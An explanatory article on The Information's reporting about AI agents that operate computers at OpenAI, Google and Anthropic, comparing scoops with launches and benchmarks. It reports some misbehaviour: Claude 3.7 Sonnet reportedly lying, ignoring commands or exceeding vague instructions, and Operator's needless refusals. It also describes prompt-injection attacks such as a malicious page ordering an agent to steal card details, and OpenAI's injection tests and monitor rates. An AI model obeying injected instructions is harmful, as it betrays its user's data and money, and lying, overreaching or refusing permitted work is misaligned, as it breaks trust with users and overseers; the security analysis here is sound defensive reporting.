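# The Information's reporting on AI agent projects at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 2024–2025

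## The Information and its first report on agents that operate a computer

The Information is a subscription news outlet in San Francisco that covers the technology industry. Between February 2024 and March 2025, it published a series of stories about AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its competitor Google, several of them before the companies had announced anything. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can take actions to complete a task with several steps, as well as answer in text. The stories became early evidence in arguments about the risks of agents and how fast AI is advancing, so their sourcing and accuracy matter.

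### The outlet and its reporters

Jessica Lessin launched The Information in December 2013 with seven colleagues, after eight years of breaking technology news at The Wall Street Journal. She thought coverage of the industry had grown repetitive and sensational, and she charged readers $39 a month or $399 a year for an alternative, according to American Journalism Review's *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only* (2013). The basic subscription still cost $399 a year in 2026. The Information says it has a staff of 73, including 41 reporters and editors.

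Lessin planned to print exclusives and long analysis and leave the big companies' announcements to other publications. Merissa Marr reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside (The) Information* (2016) that ten of the eleven most highly valued technology companies were subscribers by late 2016. Marr also reported a complaint that Lessin was too close to the people she covered. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was a subscriber and had been a groomsman at her wedding. Lessin answered that her subscribers know which stories are true and that puff pieces would be bad for business. The closeness probably helps with stories about unreleased products, since the people who know about them are often readers. It also means that a source may care a lot about what investors and rivals will read the next morning.

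The Information publishes its AI news mainly as articles labeled "Exclusive" and in AI Agenda, a newsletter sent to subscribers four times a week. Stephanie Palazzolo, formerly of Business Insider, writes the newsletter. She shared the byline on the first agent story with Amir Efrati, an executive editor who had helped launch the site. Both were on the team that won a 2023 award from a society of business journalists for The Information's breaking news on OpenAI, so they knew the company well before they wrote about its agents.

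### How a scoop reaches the public

A scoop is a news report that discloses something before the company announces it or other outlets report it. It usually comes from someone who knows about a project and speaks on condition of anonymity, but sometimes from a document, such as figures prepared for investors. The headline of a later exclusive in The Information, on the startup Mercor, includes the words "Documents Show".

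In *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) uses a New York Times article on OpenAI to show what readers can infer about a story's sources from its phrasing. If a newspaper cites an email that it has "viewed", a source showed the email to a reporter, who probably treated it as sufficient by itself. If it cites two people familiar with a discussion, two accounts agreed. If it cites "a person", as the February 2024 story on OpenAI's agents did, there was one source, and the reader is relying on the reporter's judgement that this source was credible.

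The article then goes behind a paywall, and most of the public learns of it from someone else's summary, often a short item from the news agency Reuters. In 2013 Jim Gaines, a Reuters editor, told his staff to pick up a rival's solid scoop immediately if it might influence traders, and to call sources afterwards. Bob Evans, who had worked for the agency for fifty years, objected. He had learned that a correspondent should confirm the story with equally good sources or get a formal denial, and otherwise leave it alone. He feared that Reuters would end up spreading errors (The Baron, *Editor's 'ethically dubious' order challenged*, 2013).

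The fear had some basis. In *News judgment and the pressure to pick up*, published by The Baron, Nelson Graves, a former Reuters editor who mostly defended the practice, described a failure. Reuters had relayed a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that President Obama "will name" Larry Summers to head the Federal Reserve, and two days later Summers withdrew. Reuters' *Standards & Values* does require its journalists to credit material they did not gather, even to a rival. A careful reader can therefore see that a Reuters item based on "The Information reported" adds no second source, and neither do websites that rewrite that item.

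### How a computer-using agent works

The software in the February 2024 story was a computer-using agent, which works through the screen as a person does, reading screenshots and then clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI later described its own version as a loop of perception, reasoning and action. A program takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. The model works out the next action from the user's instruction and the screenshots so far, and outputs it as, for example, a click at a certain point on the screen. The program carries out the action with a virtual mouse or keyboard, then takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats.

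Suppose that a user asks such an agent to file a taxi receipt as an expense. The run might go like this:

1. The first screenshot shows a folder of files. The model outputs a double click on the receipt.
2. The receipt is now open, and the second screenshot contains the amount, $38.50, and the date. The model outputs a click on the icon of the accounting program.
3. The program opens on a list of old reports. The model outputs a click on "New expense".
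4. A blank form appears. Over the next several rounds the model clicks on a field, types the amount, clicks on the next field and types the date.
5. A red warning appears under the date, because the form expects the day before the month. The warning is in the next screenshot, so the model can output a correction.
6. Only the "Submit" button remains. A cautious design stops here and asks the user to confirm.

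A chatbot given the same request could write an expense entry, but the user would still have to open the program and copy it in. Freethink's *OpenAI is developing “AI agents.” Here’s what that means* gives a similar example about travel, in which ChatGPT could draft an itinerary for Paris but the traveller had to book the flights and hotel rooms.

Ordinary automation software could also file the receipt, without using the screen. Many programs have an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands through which other software can use them. The automation software sends one message containing the amount, date and category, and receives a confirmation. This is quicker and more dependable than clicking, but somebody has to build the connection for each program, and plenty of programs and websites offer no suitable API. A computer-using agent needs only the buttons and forms already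 there for people, which is the advantage OpenAI stressed.

The drawback is that a task takes many small steps, each of which can go wrong. If an agent picks the right action 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 67 percent chance (0.99^40) of completing a 40-action task without a mistake. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance falls to about 13 percent. An agent that detects and corrects its mistakes, as in the fifth step above, will do better, so recovering from errors matters about as much as avoiding them.

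### The report of 7 February 2024

The Information published Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI Shifts AI Battleground to Software That Operates Devices, Automates Tasks* on 7 February 2024. They reported, in the two paragraphs that are free to read, that OpenAI was developing agent software that would automate complex tasks "by effectively taking over a customer's device". A customer might ask the agent to move data from a document into a spreadsheet for analysis, or to fill out expense reports and enter them in accounting software. The agent would then click, move the cursor and type as people do when they move between apps.

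The rest of the report is for subscribers, but other outlets have summarised or quoted it. Its most important item is a second agent, which would handle tasks on the web. McKay's *OpenAI Is Building Next-Generation AI Assistants That Can Use Your Device* quoted the examples of gathering public data about a group of companies, planning a trip within a budget and booking flights. According to the fullest summary, Android Authority's *OpenAI's next AI product could be after your job (again)* (2024), OpenAI had been working on the agents for more than a year and had trained its computer-using models on examples of people at their computers, including how they handle charts and PDFs. The device agent would need the user's permission. It was unclear when either agent would come out.

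These second-hand accounts mostly agree, but they differ on what the user's device would hold. McKay wrote that parts of the agent might be on the device, whereas ChatGPT runs entirely in the cloud. Android Authority wrote that files related to the agent's work might have to be stored on the device. The two designs would affect privacy differently, though both writers may well have been paraphrasing the same sentence.

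Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that OpenAI was developing agents because rivals like Google were catching up with ChatGPT and it was "hustling" to release something almost as revolutionary. Google launched Gemini Ultra, its most advanced model, the next morning, and The Information covered that launch and "OpenAI's Secret Agents" in the same edition of AI Agenda. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also reportedly told some developers that he wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "supersmart personal assistant for work". Business Insider's *How OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT a 'supersmart' assistant* (2024) added that this could cause friction with Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which had released early agents for its own workplace apps.

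The report's sourcing is thinner than its confident headline suggests. In the free paragraphs, Palazzolo and Efrati credit "a person with knowledge of the effort" for how the device agent would behave. They give no source for OpenAI's motive, which seems to be their own interpretation. OpenAI did not respond to The Information, according to Freethink, and did not immediately respond to Reuters.

OpenAI's general direction was already public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Control Your Computer* recalled that Altman, talking about agents on stage in November 2023, had said people would eventually just ask the computer for what they need. The technique also had precedents. *OpenAI's Next Act*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed out that OpenAI had published research in 2022 on an agent that played Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse after training on video of people playing. The startup Adept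 was already testing a system that clicked and typed in a web browser. The new information in Palazzolo and Efrati's report was that OpenAI planned to turn such agents into a product, that it had two separate efforts, and that one of them would reach beyond the browser into a customer's own files and programs.

The Information's short promotional summary of the article mentioned new privacy concerns about agents with access to users' computers. Freethink objected that language models sometimes present false information as fact, and that while a person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, an agent with access to email and credit card details may already have acted. One commenter on Slashdot (2024) worried more about employers, and expected somebody to put such software in charge of critical infrastructure because it was cheaper than human supervision. These concerns were speculative,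 since nobody outside OpenAI had tried the software. OpenAI released an agent, Operator, in January 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Operator*, described it as working inside its own web browser, which made it closer to the second agent in the report than to the first.

### What the relays changed

Most readers in February 2024 had much less detail than this. *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks*, the Reuters item by Gomes and Sriram, is a few sentences long. It opens with the agent that takes over a device, then lists the web agent's tasks, which involve company data and flight tickets, as if the two agents were one product. It omits the spreadsheet and the expense report, which were the clearest sign that OpenAI was aiming at office work. It keeps the attribution to a single person.

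Other writers dropped that too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI shifts focus to software agents that can operate your device* credits "sources familiar with the matter", and the plural makes the story look better supported than it was. OODA Loop (2024) wrote of the "advent" of OpenAI's agent software and called it a significant leap forward, almost a year before OpenAI had a product to show. Gizmodo distinguished the two agents but called the software "a new type of operating system", which seems to be its own interpretation. None of these slips is serious alone, but a reader who saw only the rewrites could easily have concluded that several insiders had described one more or less finished agent.

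### Three months earlier

The same newsletter's coverage of agents had recently been much more skeptical. During an earlier wave of enthusiasm, Palazzolo wrote an AI Agenda item about HyperWrite, a startup that promised its assistant would book flights and buy clothes online. She quoted the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who saw in it "the first glimpses of real personal agents", and noted that he was an investor in HyperWrite and that Cohere supplied it with AI software. By November 2023, her headline in The Information was "Why AI Agents Haven't Lived Up To The Hype".

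About three months later she and Efrati reported that OpenAI was staking its next big product on agents. The two stories are compatible, because the November headline was about how agents had performed and the February article was about what OpenAI intended to build. Published accounts of the February article include no success rate, demonstration or outside test, and more than a year of development without a release date could as easily mean that the problem was hard as that a breakthrough was imminent. The article was good evidence that OpenAI was putting effort into agents but weak evidence that the agents worked. About a year after Altman forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi asked in The Information's AI Agenda what had gone wrong with OpenAI's "Year of Agents".

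## Google's Project Jarvis and Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic, a smaller company founded by former OpenAI employees, released a computer-using agent before OpenAI did. On 22 October 2024 it gave outside developers a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. The Information covered that release only afterwards, but on 26 October it reported on a Google agent for the Chrome browser before Google had announced it. Google announced the product within seven weeks, so the report is unusually easy to check.

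### Anthropic's release

Anthropic released its computer use feature to developers as a public beta through its API. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), six companies, including Asana and DoorDash, had already tried it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. It was a component for programmers rather than an app. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, pointed out on the first day that developers had to provide the computer and send Claude the screenshots.

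Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark of how well AI models use computers as people do. The model completed 14.9 percent of the tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8 percent for the next-best system. It reached 22.0 percent when allowed more steps per task, so some of the failures came from running out of steps. People generally score 70 to 75 percent, according to Anthropic's companion post, *Developing a computer use model*.

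Anthropic called computer use "at times cumbersome and error-prone", said that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and told developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Because Claude worked from a series of still images, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it left a coding task and opened photos of Yellowstone National Park.

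Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers reported that the skill carried over to other software faster than they expected. A crucial part of the training was teaching Claude to count pixels so that it could work out how far to move the cursor. If training on a few simple programs carries over this well, agents could improve quickly. However, Anthropic published no measurements of this transfer, so outsiders had only the researchers' account.

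The main new danger was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other text so that an AI model reading it will obey them against its user's interest. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that flag suspicious activity, and measures to steer Claude away from posting on social media before the US election. The company argued that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so it was better to release the feature early and discover the safety problems than to add it later to a model that could cause a catastrophe. Some OpenAI employees criticized the release. Anthropic's argument is stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones, since even a limited model can lose its user's money by obeying a malicious web page.

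Palazzolo analysed the release, which Anthropic had already announced, in The Information's AI Agenda on 23 October, under the headline "Anthropic Pulls Ahead in the AI Agent Race". She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have beaten OpenAI "despite Anthropic's reputation for moving a bit slower due to safety concerns". Anthropic had released an agent before OpenAI, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was better than OpenAI's unreleased one.

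### The report on Project Jarvis

On 26 October, The Information published Erin Woo's *Google Preps AI That Takes Over Computers*. Three people with direct knowledge of the product told Woo that Google was developing AI that takes over a person's web browser to gather research, buy a product or book a flight. They said the product, codenamed Project Jarvis, was similar to what Anthropic had just announced. Two of the three said Google planned to preview it as early as December, alongside its next flagship Gemini model, which would help power it.

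The headline described a broader capability than the article did, because a browser is only one program on a computer. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing new AI that can automate web browsing tasks* (2024) contrasted Jarvis, which could reach only web pages in Chrome, with Claude, which could control a whole computer. Engadget's *Google is reportedly developing ‘Jarvis’ AI* described Jarvis slightly more loosely, as a tool for web browsers, "particularly Chrome".

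Other outlets quoted more of the paywalled article. In the passages quoted in 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Jarvis’ AI agent that works in Chrome* (2024), Woo wrote that Jarvis worked from frequent screenshots, as other computer-using agents do, and was slow because the model needed "a few seconds" before each action. If each action took three to five seconds, a 40-action task would take two to three and a half minutes. Woo also wrote that the product was for consumers and that Google might give it to early testers after the preview. The Decoder added that the December date was not fixed and that Google still had to address people's worries about giving an agent their passwords and credit card details.

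Some of this was already public. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had talked about agents at the company's developer conference in May and shown Gemini and Chrome working together. The Verge had reported that the next Gemini was due in December. The name had come up in May too, when Scott Jenson, a former Google design strategist, complained that the company wanted a Jarvis-like assistant to keep users inside its own products. Woo added that there was a specific product, with a codename, a form and a planned date.

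The Decoder also suggested that companies were turning to agents because language models were reaching a plateau. That was the writer's own theory, and the details of Jarvis don't really support it. Google planned to introduce Jarvis with a new model that would help power it, which suggests the company saw better models and agents as parts of the same effort.

### An objection from an app maker

Two days after Woo's report, Jon Victor wrote a column for The Information's AI Agenda headlined "Notion CEO Sees Flaws in Computer-Using Agents". Notion makes software for notes and documents, and Victor put its value at $10 billion. He described the idea that apps could become much less important if agents do whatever their users ask, because software that clicks the buttons for you doesn't need them to be attractive or easy to find. Victor wrote that developers of major apps disagree, citing Ivan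 Zhao, Notion's chief executive, as an example.

Victor introduced the disagreement with the words "not surprisingly" because Zhao has an interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to discount his doubts somewhat, but it doesn't make him wrong. Agents could fail because they make too many mistakes, or they could work well and still leave people wanting apps they can use and check themselves. The 14.9 percent score on OSWorld meant that the first was still a real possibility.

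### From Jarvis to Mariner

On November 5 or 6, depending on the account, Google accidentally put an internal preview of Jarvis in the Chrome Web Store, the browser's extension store. The Information reported the mistake, and Android Authority's *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you* (2024) treated it as confirmation that the product existed. People could briefly download the preview before Google removed it, but it didn't appear to work. Engadget's *Google accidentally leaked a preview of its Jarvis AI* described a reporter's attempt, which failed because of access permissions. The two outlets quoted the one-line store description differently, with the companion surfing the web "with you" in one version and "for you" in the other. The leak was good evidence of the product's name and form, but it didn't show how well Jarvis worked.

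Google announced the agent on 11 December 2024 as Project Mariner. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Google’s latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever*, wrote that its internal name had been Project Jarvis. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, presented it as an early research prototype. According to Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, it used Gemini 2.0 and worked through an experimental Chrome extension, which only "trusted testers" could try. The features match Woo's report closely:

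| | Reports on Jarvis, October 2024 | Google on Mariner, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Preview as early as December | 11 December |
| Model | Next flagship Gemini | Gemini 2.0 |
| Where it works | Chrome only | Chrome extension, active tab only |
| What it reads | Frequent screenshots | Pixels, plus the text, code, images and forms on the page |
| Speed | A few seconds before each action | "slow to complete tasks", no figure |
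| Accuracy | No figure | 83.5% on WebVoyager, but "not always accurate" |
| Users | Consumers, after a stage with early testers | Trusted testers |
| Sensitive actions | Worries about passwords and card details | User confirms purchases and some other actions |

The differences are small. Mariner could read the contents of a web page as well as the image on the screen, a capability that published accounts of Woo's report don't mention. The only Gemini 2.0 model Google released that day was an experimental version of Flash, which Hassabis called the company's "workhorse", so "flagship" was a slight overstatement. Google didn't release a consumer product in December, but Woo had written of a preview, which The Decoder summarized as a scheduled "launch".

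Mariner scored 83.5 percent on WebVoyager, which tests whether an agent can complete whole tasks on real websites. Hassabis called this the best result so far, but claimed only that navigating within a browser was "becoming technically possible". The score can't be compared with Claude's 14.9 percent on OSWorld, because the two benchmarks set different tasks, and OSWorld's go beyond the web. The companies that built the agents reported both figures.

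Google was also more cautious than Anthropic about who could use its agent. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and Google was still training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any in emails or on websites. Anthropic had opened computer use to developers generally, who each had to take precautions against prompt injection.

### The two agents by late 2026

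Google closed Mariner as a separate product on 4 May 2026, with a notice that its technology had "voyaged to other Google products", according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) described this as a merger of Mariner's features into other Gemini services. One successor is auto browse, a Chrome feature that fills in forms and builds grocery orders. Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* reported that it reached paying users in India in October 2026, and that Google warned that web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate agents. Google has partly addressed the earlier concern about passwords. Its password manager can sign the agent in to a site without showing it the password, according to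 Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

Google has also gone beyond the browser, making Woo's headline about AI that takes over computers accurate two years after it appeared. In June 2026, Google built computer use into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Developers had previously needed a separate Gemini 2.5 model (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*). On 19 November, Google introduced the feature in the Gemini app for Apple computers (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). Paying subscribers can have Gemini work across files, desktop apps and websites in a background window (Levytam, 2026, *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*).

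Claude's computer use went from a tool for developers to a feature for subscribers. In March 2026 Anthropic let people on its Pro and Max plans send Claude a job from their phones for it to do on their own computers. The feature was a research preview, an early public release that the company describes as unfinished and limits to some users. CIO Dive reported that Claude first looks for a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, and that Anthropic advised people to close medical and financial records before using it. In a comment under Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a reader reported a later Claude score of 72.5 percent on that benchmark, which would be within the human range, but cautioned that some of the tasks may not require using the screen at all. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist prompt injection and automatically scans screenshots for it, but *Computer use tool*, the company's current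 guide for developers, still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images over the user's own.

### Fewer scoops on Anthropic

The Information's clearest scoop related to Anthropic's agents came in May 2025 and was about models rather than an agent product. Parekh (2025), in *AI*, quoted much of the article, "Anthropic's Upcoming Models Will Think… And Think Some More". Two people who had used new versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus said Anthropic would release them in the coming weeks. The models could alternate between reasoning about a problem and using tools, such as web search or a database. If a tool didn't help, they could return to reasoning, work out what had gone wrong and try something else.

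The article's example was market research for a coffee shop in Manhattan's East Village. A model might first search for popular themes across the United States, then reason that national trends are a poor guide to one neighborhood and look up the ages and incomes of its residents. The models would also run the code they wrote and correct the mistakes, which matters most on long tasks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) confirmed that both could alternate between reasoning and tool use, so the article was right about the models, the timing and the main feature. The article was also fairly restrained, acknowledging that rivals might see little difference from their own reasoning models. The Decoder's *Anthropic is reportedly testing Claude models that can fix their own mistakes* made the same comparison with OpenAI's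 o3 and o4-mini. The article also reported that some users found the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet more likely to lie and ignore commands, while others said it went beyond what they had asked when their instructions were vague. These complaints are anecdotal, but they matter more for a model meant to work with less supervision.

The Information broke less news about Anthropic's agents than about OpenAI's or Google's. When Palazzolo wrote about computer use in October 2024, she mentioned the outlet's earlier reporting on OpenAI's software but none on Anthropic's. When Claude began operating subscribers' computers in March 2026, The Information again published analysis after the launch, in a column by Rocket Drew that compared Claude with OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for building personal agents. About a week later, The Information described Kairos, an unreleased always-on agent, but the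 details came from source code that Anthropic had accidentally published.

The reason is unclear. Anthropic may leak less, or it may have released its agents before anyone had much time to talk about them. The Information does have sources on the company, since it published an exclusive about Anthropic's talks with Samsung over a custom chip.

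## Why OpenAI's agent was late, and the launch of Operator

OpenAI released its first computer-using agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. By then developers had been using Anthropic's for three months, and nearly a year had passed since The Information first reported that OpenAI was building one. On 7 January the outlet reported that OpenAI's worry about prompt injection was a reason for the delay. This is relevant to the debate over whether companies release agents too early, because the worry reportedly came from inside a company with a strong commercial reason to hurry.

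### What Reuters and Bloomberg had first

In July 2024 Anna Tong and Katie Paul of Reuters reported on Strawberry, a secret OpenAI project to improve its models' reasoning. Their article, which TechCentral republished, also described an internal document that mentioned a "CUA", or computer-using agent. OpenAI wanted its models to research topics by browsing the web on their own, with the CUA taking actions based on what they found. The article is better sourced than The Information's February story, which relied on one person, because Reuters had seen the document and had a person who could explain it.

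Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024), published on 13 November, cited two people who described an agent codenamed Operator. One of them said OpenAI's leaders had told staff that day that they would release it in January, as a research preview and through the company's API. The project nearest completion was a general-purpose tool that worked in a web browser. This strongly suggested that, of the two agents in The Information's February report, the web agent would come first.

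### The report of 7 January 2025

Palazzolo's article appeared in AI Agenda under the headline "Why OpenAI is Taking So Long to Launch Agents". In the free-to-read opening, she asks the reader to imagine telling an agent to find and order an outfit for a holiday party. The agent ends up on a malicious website, where it finds instructions to forget its task, log into the reader's email and steal credit card information. She writes that the agent could be from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so she is describing a weakness of agents in general.

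The weakness exists because the user's request and the contents of a web page both go into the language model's context, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey. Training can make it more likely to follow the user's request but can't guarantee that it will.

*There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, by Landymore in Futurism, gives the fullest account of the paywalled part. An OpenAI employee told The Information that control of a computer makes prompt injection worse because browsing exposes the model to more threats and a successful attack can do far more damage. These effects multiply, so if an agent reads ten times as many untrusted pages as a chatbot, and a successful attack does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is a hundred times as great, even if the model is no easier to fool.

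Attacks on less capable products already existed. Landymore recalled that one security researcher had tricked Microsoft's Copilot into revealing an organization's emails and bank transactions, and that another had planted false "memories" in ChatGPT through an uploaded file. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024), which the site updated in January, noted that prompt injection dated back at least to GPT-3 and still had no reliable defense. It described the attack as something users do to an AI system, and a company can ban users who misbehave. In Palazzolo's example, the user is the victim of a hostile website, and a company can't ban all of those.

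It isn't clear that OpenAI's agent was late. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI planned to release it in January, Palazzolo reported that it could come out that month, and it did. Published accounts of Palazzolo's article mention no earlier date that OpenAI missed. The agent did come out later than Anthropic's, and later than readers of the February 2024 report might have expected. If prompt injection caused a delay, most of it probably came before OpenAI settled on January.

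The explanation is also flattering, since a company would rather be late out of caution than because its product doesn't work. OpenAI could easily have been late for both reasons. Operator still failed most of the tasks on one major benchmark when OpenAI released it.

### The dispute over releasing early

According to Landymore, the article also reported that some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger of prompt injection but released its agent anyway, advising developers to take "precautions to isolate Claude from sensitive data". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar criticism under his own name, saying that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for such a release, The Decoder reported. He may well have been right, but his remark is mainly a complaint about unequal treatment and is little evidence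 of how dangerous Anthropic's release was.

Anthropic had argued that it was safer to discover the problems while models were still weak. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) quoted the company giving a more ordinary reason as well, that it was releasing computer use "early for feedback from developers".

In the model card for the October release, which Willison quoted, Anthropic reported that it had built internal tests of prompt injection and trained its new models on adversarial examples. It also recommended that developers run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), restrict it to the websites it needed and have a person oversee sensitive tasks. "Laissez-faire" is therefore an unfair description of how Anthropic trained the models, but it fits their release better, because developers could ignore the recommendations.

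OpenAI made a similar choice less than five months after Anthropic. On 11 March 2025 it gave selected developers access to the model behind Operator, which they could run outside a browser. In an addition to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that a successful prompt injection could do more harm in that setting. Much as Anthropic had, it recommended that developers isolate the agent, for instance in a virtual machine, and regularly review its actions. OpenAI also carried over some of Operator's automatic safety checks and limited which developers had access, so its release was somewhat more cautious than Anthropic's, though the difference was smaller than the January quotes suggest.

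### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced the agent as a research preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Operator worked in a remote browser that the user could watch and take over at any time. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month, while Anthropic charged for computer use by the amount of work. Axios reported that one newsletter author had paid $4 for a 15-minute research task. At that rate, $200 would buy about 12.5 hours.

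Its model was called Computer-Using Agent, or CUA, the same term that Reuters had found in the internal document. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o in two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples to read a screen and click accurately. In the second, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, taught it to reason, correct errors and cope with unexpected events. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gave these success rates:

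| Benchmark | What it tests | CUA | Previous best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Using a whole computer | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Tasks on copies of typical websites | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Tasks on live websites | 87.0% | 87.0% | No figure |

The gain on OSWorld was large, given that the previous best score was only three months old. On the two web benchmarks, CUA roughly matched agents built specifically for browsing. OpenAI claimed a record on WebVoyager, but by its own figures CUA held the record only among agents that use the screen, mouse and keyboard, and tied for first overall.

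OpenAI also published a handful of trials on specific tasks. CUA succeeded in all ten attempts at entering a grocery list in a to-do app, and in all ten at making a Spotify playlist of popular 1990s songs. It found a suitable Seattle townhouse on a property website in only three of ten. When asked to find a London concert hall, it succeeded three times out of ten with an ordinary request, and eight out of ten when the user did more of the work by spelling out the hours and telling it to check the site's filters.

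### The safeguards and how well they worked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, with no attacker involved, and found 13 harmful errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before actions such as sending an email or placing an order. In tests it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator also handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, refused banking transactions, and paused on email sites if the user stopped watching. These measures limit what an attacker can gain even when the model follows instructions on a malicious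 page. The remote browser also helps by keeping the agent away from files on the user's computer.

OpenAI tested the model against prompt injection using 31 scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version. The attacks worked in 62 percent of the scenarios with no safeguards, 47 percent when OpenAI only added warnings to the model's prompt, and 23 percent, or about seven scenarios, in the final version. OpenAI's staff reviewed those seven and judged that only one was truly concerning.

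The 23 percent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose attacks that had once worked, so a typical web page is far less dangerous than the ones in the test. But OpenAI also had a chance to train against attacks of this kind, while a real attacker can keep inventing new ones until something works.

A second model monitored the screen and paused Operator when it detected a suspected attack. It caught 76 of 77 attempts by OpenAI's testers and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms were independent, a task with 40 screens would have roughly a one in eight chance of a needless pause. OpenAI said that after testers found new attacks in one session, it raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent within a day. Until then, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers may not have found the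 worst cases, because they had instructions to avoid real harm and sometimes used mock websites.

Caution made Operator less useful. On a test of needless refusals, it avoided them 55 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o.

Willison was skeptical on launch day and expected "all kinds of novel successful prompt injection style attacks" once outsiders tried the agent. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task, so that a malicious page could not reach accounts they had logged into earlier. Less than four weeks later, *ChatGPT Operator* (Willison, 2025) described a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who got Operator to leak private data.

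### Checking the reports against the product

The Information returned to the story in launch week, reporting that Operator would come out within days and describing how it would work. BGR's *ChatGPT Operator AI Agents Could Launch This Week* noted that Tibor Blaho, a software engineer, had shared evidence of an approaching launch a day before that report. The Decoder and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Launching ‘Operator’ That Can Control Your Computer This Week* made other details public.

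| What the outlets reported | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| The Information, February 2024: an agent for web tasks | Operator |
| The Information, February 2024: an agent that takes over the customer's device | Not part of the launch |
| The Information, February 2024: training on examples of people using computers | Training data included demonstrations by people |
| Bloomberg, November 2024: research preview in January | 23 January |
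| Bloomberg, November 2024: release through the API too | 11 March, for selected developers |
| The Information, via The Decoder: users can watch, take control, and save and share tasks | Users can watch, take control and save prompts; OpenAI's announcement left out sharing |
| The Information, via BGR: users stay logged in to sites between sessions | Consistent with a button that logs the user out of every site |
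| The Information, via BGR: no control of Gmail at first | Gmail appears in OpenAI's examples, under the user's supervision |
| The Information, via Gizmodo: the user completes the checkout | The user enters payment details and approves the order |

The launch-week report was mostly right, which is unsurprising because the product was nearly finished. The clearest discrepancy concerns Gmail. OpenAI showed Operator drafting a message in Gmail, and used a warning about Gmail's address to illustrate how Operator pauses when the user is inattentive. OpenAI may have changed its mind late, or the source may have mistaken a restriction on Gmail for a ban.

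The February 2024 report proved less accurate, because its headline was about software that operates devices, and Operator used a remote browser instead of controlling the user's device. Gizmodo repeated this idea in January 2025 with a headline about controlling "Your Computer", and described screenshots of the user's own browser going to OpenAI.

### Influence on the argument about agent risk

The best-documented effect of the 7 January report was on other journalists' coverage. Landymore and The Decoder both credited The Information, and Landymore used its reporting to ask why other companies weren't as cautious and whether OpenAI had gained enough time to build stronger safeguards.

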